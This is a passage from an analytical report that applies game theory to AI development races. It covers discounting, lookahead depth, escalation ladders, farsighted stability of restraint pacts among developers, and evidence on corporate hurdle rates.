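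Tan's comparison leaves out the case where neither state deploys. Both would then get 0, which is better than −1.8, so a state that trusted its rival to wait would wait too. That trust may not last if V is expected to grow. Once V exceeds 6.25, deployment is worthwhile for its own sake. If each state expected the other to deploy at that point, each would want to deploy slightly earlier, and repeating this reasoning would lower the value of V at which they deploy to 1.25. An agreement to wait would therefore have to remain credible even after deployment became profitable.

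Tan proposes changing the payoffs by sharing the prize or requiring the deploying state to post collateral. With the numbers above, the suicide region closes if the follower receives at least 44% of the prize. A later draft sets the ideal penalty for unsafe deployment at 2D, so that the leader takes account of both states' losses. Tan accepts, however, that nobody could post that much collateral for a global catastrophe. Verification could give the states more time while both are far from AGI. Near the end, it might also alarm the follower into deploying an unsafe system before its rival finishes.

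### How long the lead lasts

The case for racing becomes much weaker if the prize doesn't last as long as the harm from a disaster. In the earlier example, racing added 5 percentage points to the risk of disaster and was worth +1 to a developer with a discount rate of 5%. If the winner's advantage eroded by 1.7% a year, that gain would disappear, even though half of the advantage would remain after 40 years. If it eroded by 5% a year, racing would be worth −1 at a discount rate of 5% and −0.7 at 20%, so the patient developer would have the stronger reason to hold back.

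Sharing also reduces the incentive to race. If the winner kept only half of its gain of 1 point a year, the expected permanent benefit of racing would equal the expected permanent loss. Racing would then bring a net loss of 1 point at any discount rate. Sharing works only if the loser believes that the winner will share, so the commitment problem arises again. A transfer before the race ends, or a stake that the winner could not take back, would be more convincing than a promise.

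Patience can also undermine cooperation in the same repeated game where it helped before, depending on w, the chance that a breach settles the contest before the victim can respond. With the original payoffs, the violator gains the following compared with keeping the agreement:

| Chance that a breach is decisive (w) | Gain from a breach at δ = 0.5 | Gain from a breach at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +1 | −7 |
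| 50% | +2 | +2 |
| 75% | +3 | +11 |

Patience makes a breach less attractive when w is below 50%, because the likely result is a long punishment, and more attractive when w is above 50%, because the likely result is a long period of dominance. The developers' preferences are the same in every row, so people who disagree about the effect of patience may actually disagree about whether the victim could recover.

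Whether patience favours racing also depends on how much a developer can reduce the danger by slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down reduces the hazard it faces, which protects the future profits that a patient leader values more. In Tan's game, a state cannot reduce the danger by waiting if its rival is about to deploy. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption better fits a developer with a long lead, and Tan's better fits one that is level with a determined rival. The same patient developer could therefore have good reason to slow down while it is well ahead and to race once its rival has caught up.

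## How many moves ahead a player looks

Most of the players discussed so far can work out every consequence of a choice but differ in how much weight they give those consequences. The players in this section differ in lookahead depth, k, the number of moves they work through before choosing. A myopic player here has k = 1 and sees only the immediate result of its own move. Its discount factor may still be 1, so it would give full weight to a disaster twenty moves away if it could foresee it.

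### An escalation ladder

Suppose A and B take turns on a ladder with four positions. The player whose turn it is can either climb or stop, and stopping ends the game with the payoffs shown. Disaster is unavoidable once they reach the fourth position, so nobody can stop there.

| Position | Who moves | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | B | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | A | 1 | 2 |
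| 4 | nobody | 2 (apparent) | 0 (apparent) |
| Disaster | | −5 | −5 |

A player whose search stops before the game ends must assign a value to the last position it sees. We assume that it uses the payoffs in the table for this. We also assume that a player looking k moves ahead expects the next mover to look k − 1 moves ahead, because the player's own search goes no further. *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing* (Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta, 2018) uses this rule.

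Two myopic players reach disaster through moves that each appear to improve the mover's payoff. A climbs to get 3 instead of 2, B climbs to get 2 instead of 1, and A climbs again to get 2 instead of 1.

If both players look two moves ahead, they stay at the start. A expects that if it climbs to position 2, B will climb to position 3, where A gets only 1. This forecast is wrong because B also looks two moves ahead. B would expect A to climb from position 3 to position 4, leaving B with 0, so B would stop at position 2. If A had known this, it would have climbed and got 3.

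Now suppose A is myopic, and B looks two moves ahead and knows that A is myopic. A climbs to position 2. B foresees that A would climb again if it got the chance, so B stops and the payoffs are (3, 1). B has averted the disaster, but A gains from being myopic, while B gets 1 instead of the 2 it would have had if A had also looked two moves ahead.

| A looks ahead | B looks ahead | Where it ends | Payoffs (A, B) |
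|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | disaster | −5, −5 |
| 2 | 2 | position 1 | 2, 2 |
| 1 | 2 | position 2 | 3, 1 |
| 1 | 3 | disaster | −5, −5 |
| 3 | 3 | position 3 | 1, 2 |
| 4 | 4 | position 1 | 2, 2 |

The players in this table don't discount future payoffs, so making them more patient would change nothing. Looking further ahead also wouldn't help a very impatient player. Suppose each position yields its payoff for one round, and A, at position 3, sees that climbing would lead to the disaster one round later. With a discount factor of δ, stopping is worth 1 + δ over the two rounds and climbing is worth 2 − 5δ. If δ is below 1/6, A climbs despite seeing the disaster ahead.

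### The value at the edge of the search

The fifth row of the table is odd because two players who look three moves ahead do worse than two who look only two. At the start, A can see position 4 but not the disaster just beyond it, so it expects that it would climb from position 3, leaving B with 0. It expects B to foresee this and stop at position 2, so A climbs. B is one move nearer the disaster and can see it. B expects A to see it too and stop at position 3, so B climbs. A does stop, and A gets 1 while B gets 2.

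A could have avoided this without a deeper search by assigning position 4 a lower value. If A thought that position 4 led to disaster with probability p and otherwise gave its apparent payoff, A would value it at 2 − 7p. Once p exceeds 1/7, that is less than the payoff of 1 that A gets by stopping at position 3. An A that looks three moves ahead then stays at the start. Even two myopic players would avoid disaster, because A would stop at position 3. A rough sense of danger can therefore substitute for an extra move of search, provided that the player applies it to the right position.

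Chess and checkers programs also have to value the last position they can foresee. *Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Learning* (Jehiel, 2003) describes how programmers score a position by adding up weighted criteria, such as the number of pieces ahead, and adjust the weights to fit how often such positions led to wins in recorded games. Nobody has a record of AI races that ended in catastrophe, so a developer's valuation of its last foreseeable position is much harder to correct.

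Another method, used in *Computing rational decisions in extensive games with limited foresight* (Turrini, 2018), is to sample ways the game might continue and average the results. On the ladder, a single sample from position 4 would reveal the disaster. But the moves are sampled at random, whether or not any player would want to make them. If nine of ten continuations were worth 2 to A and the tenth were worth −5, the average would be 1.3, and A would climb from position 3. That would be a serious mistake if its rival would choose the tenth.

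### What a rival can see

The fourth row of the table shows a different way that looking further ahead can fail. B looks three moves ahead, sees the disaster and assumes that A will see it too. B therefore climbs to position 3, expecting A to stop there, but A is myopic and its next move takes them both into disaster. If B had looked only two moves ahead, it would have stopped. The extra foresight helps B only if it also knows how few moves ahead A looks.

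Turrini models such beliefs explicitly. Each player has beliefs about what the others can see, how they value it, what they believe about others, and so on. The main restriction is that a player who can't see part of the game can't believe that another player sees it. Given these beliefs, each player chooses the best response to what it expects the others to do. Turrini proves that a solution always exists, and that backward induction is the special case in which everyone sees the whole game and knows that the others do. The time needed to find a solution grows polynomially with the size of the game tree, but the tree can grow exponentially with the number of moves, so this helps less with long contests.

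*Limited Foresight Equilibrium* (Rampal 2022) also models players who are unsure how far ahead their rivals look. Suppose B sees the whole ladder and thinks A is myopic with probability m. Climbing from position 2 is then worth 2 − 7m to B, so B stops if m is above 1/7. A farsighted A that knows this will climb at the start, as a myopic A would, and collect 3. A developer can therefore profit from a reputation for not thinking ahead, though it takes the risk that its rival won't stop.

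### Forecasts that are short but correct

The players on the ladder sometimes predict each other wrongly. In *Limited horizon forecast in repeated alternate games* (Jehiel, 1995), players forecast only a limited number of moves, but in equilibrium their forecasts are correct, including those about what would follow actions they don't take. Two players move in turn forever, and each chooses the action with the highest average payoff over the periods it can foresee. Jehiel proves that such equilibria always exist when the players have finitely many actions, and that they are cyclical.

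*Learning to Play Limited Forecast Equilibria* (Jehiel, 1998) adds a discount factor for each player, separate from its length of foresight. It also explains how players' forecasts could become correct. Players begin with a range of forecasting rules and lose confidence in those that fit badly with what happens, while occasionally making random mistakes. As mistakes become rare, play almost surely settles into one of the equilibria. Companies that release models several times a year might learn this way, but companies in a contest that happens only once cannot.

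The forecasts also cover a player's own later moves. Jehiel illustrates why with a single player that sees one period beyond its current choice. It can take a payoff of 1 and finish, or take nothing and continue. If it continues, it can take 2 and then lose at least 0.5, or take nothing again and then choose between 2 and −1. A naive planner continues, intending to take the 2 next, but changes its mind when it gets there and sees the loss that would follow. An experienced player knows from the start that it would change its mind, though it can't yet see why. It values the unseen last choice at 0.5, the average of 2 and −1, so it takes the 1 immediately. The naive planner ends up with 2, but only because the plan it switches to is, by luck, the best one. A developer that races now because it intends to pause later is relying on the same sort of forecast about itself.

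A longer horizon can hurt the player who has it, even when all forecasts are correct. In another of Jehiel's examples, player 1 chooses U or D and player 2 chooses L or R. They take turns, and each action stays in force until that player's next turn. Neither player discounts future payoffs, and player 2 looks one period ahead.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **D** | 3, 5 | 1, 6 |

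If player 1 is myopic, it answers R with U, which gives it 2 instead of 1. Player 2 foresees that playing R against D would give it 6 and then 2, while L would give it 5 both times, so it always plays L and player 1 averages 3. If player 1 has perfect foresight, it stays with D after R. It expects L next whatever it does, so D gives it 1 and then 3, while U gives it 2 and then 1. Player 2 can then alternate between L and R, which lowers player 1's average to 2.

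Player 1 plays D throughout in both cases. The cases differ in how it would respond to R, and its myopia works like a commitment to retaliate. This resembles the situation of a breach victim who is tempted to forgive because a fresh start would leave it better off. *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation* (Jehiel, 2001) applies limited forecasts to the repeated prisoner's dilemma and finds that short foresight can sometimes produce cooperation.

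In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess, a player with perfect foresight never does worse than one with less, at least when the opponent also has perfect foresight. Rivals in an AI race can both lose, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

### When looking further helps

Mirrokni and colleagues compare myopic play with deeper search in several standard games, and the effect depends on the game.

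In a cost-sharing game, lookahead helps players coordinate. For example, suppose ten companies share an old safety-testing system that costs 9.9 in total, or 0.99 each, and a new one would cost 1 in total. A company that switched alone would pay 1, so a myopic company stays. A company that looks two moves ahead sees that if it switched, a second would follow, because staying would then cost the second company 1.1 and switching only 0.5. The first company would also pay 0.5, so it switches. In the general version with n players, myopic play can leave the total cost n times as high as necessary. If players look k moves ahead, the total is at most n/k times as high as necessary. A developer deciding whether to be the first to slow down might reason the same way, if its rivals would gain by following.

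Lookahead makes competition fiercer when each player expects its rival to give way. Two firms take turns choosing how much to produce, and the price is 1 minus their total output. With no production costs, myopic firms produce 1/3 each. A firm that looks two moves ahead also counts its profit after the rival's reply, and it expects the rival to cut output by half of any increase. Against a rival's output of $q_j$, it therefore chooses the $q$ that maximizes

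$$q(1-q-q_j)+q\left(1-q-\frac{1-q}{2}\right),$$

which gives $q=\tfrac12-\tfrac13 q_j$. Both firms end up producing 3/8, or 12.5% more than before. Their customers gain, but each firm's profit falls by about 16%. Each has overestimated how far the other would retreat, because the other is looking ahead too. Searching deeper still brings output down slightly, to 10.9% above the myopic level. If output stood for the speed of AI development, the same foresight would make both developers go faster.

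In another game, Mirrokni and colleagues show that looking two moves ahead can be arbitrarily bad for society. Two players choose a bad, middling or good action, and each receives what its own action adds to a shared total. That total can be made as large as one likes if both choose the good action, but is only 12 if both choose the bad one. Myopic players move up to the good action because each step brings a high immediate reward. A player that looks two moves ahead foresees its reward shrinking once the other responds. It expects to keep 6 from the bad action, 4 from the middling one and 5 from the good one, so both players choose the bad one. The players themselves lose nothing, since each would get only 5 if both chose the good action. The loss to society comes mostly from how the game rewards the players, and foresight lets them act on those incentives.

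Deeper search can also fail for a purely computational reason. In 1980 Dana Nau and Don Beal found artificial games in which searching further led to worse moves. Jehiel explains that the search treats its estimates of the furthest positions it reaches as exact. Choosing the best of many noisy estimates tends to select one that is too high, and this error can build up as the search works back to the present move. More depth therefore hurts when distant positions are no easier to judge than near ones. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), the problem is worst when there are many possible moves, neighbouring positions differ widely in value and the scoring is coarse. The problem isn't widespread in real games, and deeper search was a main reason for the success of the chess computer Deep Blue. It is unclear whether AI competition resembles chess in this respect,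 but forecasts of a world with much more capable AI are hardly more reliable than judgments about the present one.

### Agents that learn their rivals' strategies

In a repeated game, a player can learn its rival's strategy from past moves. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) proves a result about the outcome of this learning when agents need not choose optimally every time. A "reasonably reasoning" agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and its plans eventually come close to the best response to those beliefs.

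In Kang's main example, the agent considers a finite set of strategies that its rival might be following. It draws one at random, according to its current beliefs, and plays a best response to it. Kang considers this more realistic for language models than exact maximization. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, relying on a single draw lowers the agent's expected payoff by at most the probability that two independent draws would differ. This limit is 0.18 if the agent assigns 90% probability to one strategy and 10% to another, and the loss disappears as the agent learns.

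The result depends on how far ahead the agent plans:

- Non-myopic agents choose a plan for the rest of the game. Their play eventually comes as close as one likes to a Nash equilibrium of the remaining repeated game.
- Myopic agents predict only the rival's next move and choose the best response for that round. They eventually reach an approximate Nash equilibrium of the single round.

In the payoff table at the start of this report, the only equilibrium of a single round is for both developers to be fast. Myopic agents would therefore end up racing even with a discount factor of 0.99, because their decision rule doesn't use it. Non-myopic agents could settle on mutual care if they were patient enough. But permanent racing is also a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, and the theorem doesn't determine which of the two they reach. It also doesn't require subgame perfection, so an agreement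 might depend on a threat that nobody would carry out.

The proofs assume that everyone sees all past actions and that the same game repeats forever. They exclude some adversarial games, such as rock-paper-scissors, but cover the developers' game. Kang adds two conditions for agents that draw from a menu of strategies: the menu must include the rival's true strategy, and experience must eventually rule out any strategy that would call for a different response. Non-myopic agents must also carry out the plans they select.

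The menu is less likely to contain the true strategy when the rival is learning too. Kang points out that a learning rival still follows a fixed rule that maps past events to actions, but the agent's menu must then contain that whole rule, including how the rival learns. The theorems also don't limit how long learning takes. On the escalation ladder, a myopic A would discover what lies beyond position 4 only by going there.

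## Which agreements farsighted players keep

Players on the escalation ladder move in a fixed order, but a party to an agreement can usually leave at any time, and the others may then follow, stay or bring the leaver back. Game theorists study such situations by asking which outcomes no group of players would want to leave. In this section, a myopic player judges a departure by its immediate result, while a farsighted player judges it by the final outcome after the others have reacted.

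### A pact among six developers

Suppose there are six AI developers, and each one that restrains itself gives all six, itself included, a benefit of 1 but loses 2.5. No developer would restrain itself alone. Developers can form a pact, which they join or leave one at a time. Its members restrain themselves only if they gain by doing so together, which takes at least three members. Each member of a pact of s developers then gets s − 2.5, and each outsider gets s. With fewer than three members, nobody restrains itself and everyone gets 0.

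| Members | Each member gets | A leaver gets immediately | A leaver gets in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 5 | 3 |

Myopic developers compare the second and third columns. They leave a pact of six, five or four, but stay in a pact of three because it would lapse if one of them left. No outsider joins the three, since it would give up 3 to get 1.5. Three is therefore the only size at which a pact restrains its members and no myopic developer wants to join or leave.

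Farsighted developers compare the second column with the fourth, which one can fill in from the top:

1. A pact of three holds, because a member that left would get 0 instead of 0.5.
2. In a pact of four, a member that leaves ends up outside a pact of three and gets 3 instead of 1.5, so it leaves.
3. In a pact of five, a member foresees that if it leaves, another will follow. It still ends up with 3, which is more than 2.5, so it leaves too.
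4. In a pact of six, a leaver would set off the whole chain from five to four to three. It would end up with 3 instead of 3.5, so it stays.

Farsighted developers can therefore sustain a pact of either three or six. The pact of six lasts because a developer that left would be worse off with the pact of three that remained. A better fallback would make leaving worthwhile. If restraint reduced a developer's payoff by 3.5 instead of 2.5, the smallest worthwhile pact would have four members. A developer that left the full pact would then end up with 4 instead of 2.5, so only the pact of four would last. With five developers, foresight sustains only a pact of three, and with seven or eight, at most six restrain themselves.

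Farsighted developers keep the agreement only if they are also patient enough, because a developer that leaves gets 5, then 4, before its payoff falls to 3. If each stage lasts one period, staying is better only if the discount factor δ is at least 0.82. If one developer leaves each quarter, this equals an annual discount factor of 0.46, so a pact can last with much less patient members if they react quickly.

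### Accepting a bad outcome on the way to a good one

The fourth column uses an idea called *indirect dominance*. Outcome y indirectly dominates outcome x if a chain of moves leads from x to y and everyone who makes a move prefers y to the outcome they are moving away from. In symbols, the chain runs from $y_0=x$ to $y_m=y$, a group $S_k$ has the power to change $y_{k-1}$ into $y_k$, and

$$u_i(y)>u_i(y_{k-1})\quad\text{for every member } i \text{ of } S_k.$$

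If the chain has one move, this is ordinary, or direct, dominance. With more moves, a group may choose an outcome it doesn't want because it expects others to change that outcome. A pact of three indirectly dominates a pact of five, since both leavers prefer 3 points to what they had. It doesn't dominate the pact of six, because the first leaver would lose half a point.

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern defined a *stable set* as a set of outcomes in which no outcome directly dominates another and every outcome outside the set is directly dominated by one inside it. Harsanyi (1974), in *An Equilibrium-Point Interpretation of Stable Sets and a Proposed Alternative Definition*, objected that this definition neglects indirect dominance. A group might propose an unstable outcome because it wants the stable one that would follow.

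The *farsighted stable set* replaces direct dominance with indirect dominance in von Neumann and Morgenstern's definition of a stable set. Harsanyi's version allowed a departing group to dictate everyone else's payoffs, as if a developer leaving the pact could order the other five to keep restraining themselves. This flaw makes little difference when players are myopic, but farsighted players care about how the others will react, and those payoffs affect the reaction. *The Farsighted Stable Set* (Ray and Vohra, 2015) corrects the flaw by letting a group control only its own affairs.

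In *Farsighted Coalitional Stability*, Chwe (1994) proposed a more cautious test for players who can act together but cannot make binding contracts. An outcome passes if every departure from it could lead, immediately or after further moves, to an outcome that also passes and that at least one of the players who left doesn't prefer to the original. The *largest consistent set* is the largest set of outcomes that meets this definition.

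Suzuki and Muto (2000) describe the farsighted stable set as optimistic and the largest consistent set as pessimistic. In the farsighted stable set, players leave an agreement if at least one sequence of reactions would make them better off, while in the largest consistent set they leave only if every possible sequence would. The farsighted stable set always lies inside the largest consistent set.

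### What the two tests allow

In the six-developer game, the largest consistent set contains every pact of three or more, so it rules out only the pacts that do nothing. It includes the pacts of four and five, even though their members would gain by leaving in the chain above. Suppose developers 1, 2, 3 and 4 have a pact and developer 4 considers leaving. Developer 1 might then leave too, the pact would lapse, and developer 4 would have to rejoin to restore it, ending up with 0.5 instead of 1.5. A sufficiently pessimistic developer 4 therefore stays.

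Each farsighted stable set of the same game contains the full pact and exactly one of the 20 possible pacts of three. If that pact consists of developers 2, 3 and 4, for example, a pact of developers 1, 2 and 3 fails the test, because developer 1 can leave in the hope that developer 4 will take its place. Everyone gets 0 in the meantime, but if developer 4 joins, developer 1 ends up with 3 instead of 0.5. It could just as well happen that nobody else joins and developer 1 has to return.

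A pact in which all six developers restrain themselves passes both tests. But the developers might not reach it from a pact of three, because an outsider that joined alone would expect the pact to shrink back again. If the three outsiders could join together, they would each get 3.5 instead of 3. Myopic developers would then alternate between joining as a group and leaving one by one. For farsighted developers, the full pact would be a farsighted stable set by itself. A treaty that takes effect only once every developer has signed could therefore bring about the full pact, which separate invitations would not.

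### Reactions that are too convenient

Both tests can rely on reactions that no sensible player would choose. *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set* (Vohra and Ray, 2018) gives an example in which two players start with 1 point each. Player 1 can give this up and let player 2 choose either 10 points for each player or 20 for player 2 and none for player 1. The farsighted stable set excludes the starting outcome because player 1 might move in the hope of getting 10. But player 2 would take the 20, so player 1 should stay.

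The largest consistent set gives the right answer here, but it gives the wrong one if the 20 is changed to a 5. Player 2 would then choose 10 points each, so player 1 should move. The largest consistent set still includes the starting point, because it allows player 1 to stay there for fear of a choice that player 2 has no reason to make. Dutta and Vohra (2017), in *Rational expectations and farsighted stability*, use a similar pair of examples to argue that neither optimism nor pessimism is a sound general assumption.

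They remedy this by specifying what everyone expects to happen next from each outcome. A group that moves must have no better move available. All players must share the same expectations, which must depend only on the current outcome, not on how it came about.

The last requirement matters for the pacts of three. Developers 2 and 3 remain whether developer 1 leaves its pact with them or developer 4 leaves its own. If everyone expects developer 1 to then join developers 2 and 3, developer 1 has no reason to leave its pact, but developer 4 can safely leave its own. At most one of the two pacts can therefore be stable.

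Vohra and Ray let expectations depend on history, so everyone can expect that whichever developer left will be the one that returns. Both pacts can then hold. But their test is stricter than Dutta and Vohra's in another respect, because no group may have a better alternative at any point, even a group that nobody expected to move.

Vohra and Ray prove that a farsighted stable set passes this stricter test if it has two properties. First, a player can be held to a lower payoff without harming the others. If a player gets more in stable outcome A than in stable outcome B, some stable outcome C gives that player no more than B does and everyone else at least as much as A does. Second, if a group could secure its part of a stable outcome by itself, it does not prefer that outcome to any other stable outcome.

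*Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set Revisited* (Newton, 2020) gave a counterexample to a key step in the proof, and *Corrigendum to “Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set”* (Newton, 2021) reports that the step holds under alternative conditions. The corrected theorem still doesn't cover the developers' pact, because it assumes that a group's move leaves the payoffs of unrelated groups unchanged. A developer that leaves the pact also makes the existing outsiders worse off.

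Players may also disagree about what will happen next. Bloch and van den Nouweland (2019), in *Farsighted Stability With Heterogeneous Expectations*, find that allowing for this greatly increases the number of outcomes that can be farsightedly stable. If one developer expects a departure to bring down the whole pact and another expects the rest to carry on, the first will stay and the second will leave. An agreement could reduce this disagreement by stating how the remaining members will respond to a departure, as long as they would want to follow through.

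These issues don't matter in every setting. *Matching markets with farsighted couples* (Atay, Funck and colleagues, 2023) studies the assignment of couples to hospital jobs. A single assignment forms a farsighted stable set exactly when it is stable for myopic participants, but some of these markets have no farsighted stable set. Kimya (2023) gives two general conditions under which there is exactly one farsighted stable set, it equals the largest consistent set, and convenient reactions are not a problem. The two sets differ for the developers' pact, so the pact doesn't meet these conditions.

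### Seeing only part of the chain

Players may foresee only some reactions. In *Limited Farsightedness in Priority-Based Matching* (Atay, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch, 2022), a player with horizon k compares its present situation with the one k moves later, or with the final one if the chain of moves ends sooner. Unlike lookahead in a game tree, this comparison doesn't require a fixed order of moves.

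In the six-developer pact, a member considering whether to leave would see the following:

| Horizon k | Pact it foresees after leaving | Payoff it foresees | Does it leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | five | 5 | yes |
| 2 | four | 4 | yes |
| 3 or more | three | 3 | no |

A developer that foresees only one further departure still leaves the agreement, as a developer with no foresight would, because it expects a payoff of 4, which is more than its current 3.5.

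Atay, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch calculate how much foresight is enough in a different problem, assigning objects such as houses or school places to people. Each object has a priority ranking of the people. In the *top trading cycles* method, each person points to their favourite object and each object points to the person with the highest priority for it. Everyone in a loop gets the object they pointed to and leaves, and the rest repeat the procedure.

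This assignment cannot be changed to make someone better off without making someone else worse off, but myopic people may still want to upset it. It becomes stable by itself once people look at least 3γ − 1 moves ahead, where γ is the number of people in the largest loop. Each person in a loop may need up to three moves to claim the object for which they have top priority, give it up, and take the one they want. A horizon of five is enough if no loop has more than two people, but the guarantee requires a horizon of 11 if the largest loop has four.

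More foresight can also undermine an assignment. Deferred acceptance, another common method, produces an assignment that is stable for myopic people but may not belong to any stable set once they look far enough ahead. An agreement that works for myopic parties may therefore not work for farsighted ones.

### One myopic member

Foresight may also differ between players. If one of the six developers is myopic, it leaves the full pact to get 5. Others then leave one by one until three remain in the pact. The farsighted developers end up with either 3 or 0.5 instead of 3.5, even though they understood what would happen.

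Suspicion that another developer will leave can be enough to cause this. A farsighted developer that leaves first gets a payoff of 3. If it stays and another developer leaves, five members remain, and two more will leave before the pact settles at three. If each of the five is equally likely to be one of those two, a member that stayed gets 1.5 on average. Staying is therefore better only if the chance that another developer will leave is at most 25%.

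The farsighted developers could instead pay the myopic one to stay. It would gain 1.5 by leaving, so each of the other five would have to pay slightly more than 0.3. They would keep almost 3.2 each, which is still better than leaving. With two myopic developers, the other four would have to pay 0.75 each. They would be left with 2.75 and would rather leave.

A penalty for leaving of slightly more than 1.5 would keep any number of myopic developers, even six, in the full pact. It wouldn't help them form the pact, though, because an outsider to a pact of three would still lose by joining alone.

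### Lessons from environmental agreements

The pact resembles the agreements in models of international environmental cooperation, where each country would like the others to cut pollution. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews this literature. The early models assume that countries are myopic, and typically only two or three join an agreement. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2006) showed that in a common version of the model, no stable agreement has more than four members, however many countries there are.

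Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis also considered farsighted countries, which foresee that leaving or joining an agreement may lead others to do the same. The resulting agreement can be of any size, and they derived conditions under which the set of farsighted stable agreements is unique. Aart de Zeeuw extended the analysis in 2008 to pollution that accumulates over time.

Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis describe foresight as a middle course between two cruder assumptions. A myopic country expects all the other members to stay in the agreement if it leaves. Other models assume that a single departure destroys the agreement, which makes full cooperation easy to sustain. In the six-developer example, the second assumption would leave any developer that quits with 0, so pacts of four, five and six would all hold. With foresight, only the pact of six holds, and by a margin of half a point instead of 3.5.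 A model that assumes total collapse may therefore make an AI agreement look much more secure than it is.

Agreements with many members may also achieve little. According to Grabisch and colleagues' review, in one model where countries differ, large agreements are stable only if they include countries that suffer little from pollution and gain a lot from emitting. Such agreements hardly reduce emissions. An AI pact might likewise have many signatories because it requires little of the developers whose restraint would matter most.

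In Grabisch and colleagues' model, countries join or leave an agreement one at a time, and a country is more likely to make a move the more it gains from it. A country is "farsighted till horizon τ" if it takes part only in sequences of moves that give it, after τ steps, at least what it would get by acting alone. Its payoff from a sequence is the total change in the agreement's value caused by its own arrivals and departures. A country with τ = 1 is myopic.

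This is a weaker kind of foresight than indirect dominance. It compares taking part with staying alone, but doesn't account for whether leaving would cause others to leave. Grabisch and colleagues equate it with individual rationality, the requirement that nobody do worse than they could alone.

The numerical example has four countries, three of which suffer from pollution. All 36 possible sequences end in an agreement between two countries. Foresight rules out the 30 in which the fourth country joins first, because it would eventually leave and would have done better alone. Foresight therefore changes how the agreement forms but not its size. Total emissions are 14.4 with this agreement, 15.7 without one, and 11.25 if all four countries cooperate.

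A cost of leaving has a larger effect. Once it reaches 1.424, the amount the fourth country would gain by leaving an agreement of all four, no country leaves any agreement. If the fourth country joins first, all four now end up cooperating, and each does at least as well as it would alone. But in the model, the fourth country joins first only 19% of the time. The other 81% of the time, the process still stops at two countries, because a cost of leaving gives no country a reason to join.

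### Applications to AI

The models of AI competition by Abraham and colleagues, Fudenberg and Koh, and Stafford and Trager use Nash equilibrium and its stricter versions, not indirect dominance, the largest consistent set or farsighted stable sets. They account for other players' reactions by specifying who can do what and when. Economists have applied the tools in this section to voting, matching and environmental agreements. Horizon-k foresight comes from matching problems and the τ version from environmental ones. The six-developer pact is an invented example.

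Some games have no stable set as von Neumann and Morgenstern originally defined it. *What is a VNM stable set, really?* (Nisan, 2021), a related post on the AI Alignment Forum, generalizes the definition so that a stable set always exists, by allowing players to have different beliefs. Nisan presents this as a tentative step towards a cooperative theory of "open-source" games, in which players can read each other's decision procedures. The post does not model companies or governments deciding whether to leave a pact.

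Applying these tools to AI companies would require changing at least one assumption. The six-developer model assumes that a developer that leaves the pact and later returns is back where it started. In a real race, it might return with a lead, and the others might no longer be willing to restrain themselves alongside it. Departures might then continue past three, which would make leaving the full pact less attractive. Alternatively, the first developer to leave might win before the departures ended, which would make leaving more attractive.

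## The time horizons of companies and governments

To apply these results to real developers, a modeller has to estimate numerically how patient they are. Economists have asked companies about their required returns for decades, and political scientists have studied how far ahead leaders look. Little of this research concerns AI, and much of it doesn't separate patience from other factors.

### Required rates of return

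Companies usually approve an investment only if its expected return exceeds a *hurdle rate*, which they also use to discount later earnings. *A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies' Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates* (Poterba and Summers, 1995) reports the results of a questionnaire sent to the chief executives of the Fortune 1,000 in 1990. The average hurdle rate was 12.2% a year after inflation, well above the roughly 7% that shareholders had historically earned. On average, about a fifth of research spending went to projects with no expected payoff within five years. Only 228 executives answered any of the questions, and those who worried most about short-sightedness may have been the most likely to reply.

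At a discount rate of 12.2% a year, a payoff ten years away keeps 32% of its value, compared with 51% at 7%. But in the repeated game in the payoff table, two companies with that rate, which is equivalent to an annual discount factor of 0.89, could still keep an agreement to be careful if they trusted each other, even if a breach took six years to discover. In Gan's model, raising the assumed discount rate from 3% to 12.2% would increase the share of the labs' haste due to discounting and uncounted hazard from about a tenth to about a third, and the contest for the prize would still explain the rest.

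A high hurdle rate does not necessarily mean that a company is impatient. Jagannathan, Meier and Tarhan, in *The Cross-Section of Hurdle Rates for Capital Budgeting*, argue that companies add a premium to their cost of capital because investing now gives up the option to wait. Suppose a project costs 100 and is equally likely to be worth 150 or 60. Investing now yields an expected profit of 5. Waiting a year to find out which, and investing only in the good case, yields an expected profit of 25, so even a patient company may turn the project down today.

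Rivalry can remove the option to wait, because a competitor may take the opportunity first. This would fit the few answers Poterba and Summers received about which projects get low hurdle rates. The answers suggested that companies set low rates for strategic projects, such as entering a new market or defending market share. A company's highest and lowest rates differed by 11 percentage points on average. Frontier AI is a strategic project for most companies that pursue it, so an average hurdle rate probably overstates how heavily they discount its returns.

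Some managers also raise hurdle rates to offset optimistic forecasts from their own staff, which favours quick projects even if they don't intend it. Raising the rate from 8% to 12% cuts the present value of a payoff five years away by 17%, and of one ten years away by about 30%.

A modeller also can't infer a company's discount rate from financial markets. Gormsen and Huber (2023), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, find that companies take many years to adjust their discount rates to changes in their cost of capital. NBER's *Firms’ Discount Rates and Investment*, which summarizes their work, reports that a company moves its discount rate by only 0.25 percentage points for each 1-point change in its cost of capital, and by about 0.6 points over twelve years or more. *Sticky Discount Rates* points out that if a company keeps the same nominal rate while inflation rises, its real discount rate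 falls, so it becomes more patient without deciding to.

In *Presidential Address*, Graham (2022) surveyed chief financial officers and found that hurdle rates had barely changed in 35 years, even though interest rates had fallen sharply. He suggests that companies set hurdle rates high to leave room for unpleasant surprises. His respondents also considered their plans reliable only two years ahead, a limit that a model should represent through lookahead depth (k) rather than the discount rate.

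For a company, a real discount rate of 7% to 12% a year is a reasonable starting point, with a separate limit on foresight. If a model's prediction reverses within that range, the evidence on hurdle rates doesn't show which prediction is right.

### Pressure for quick results

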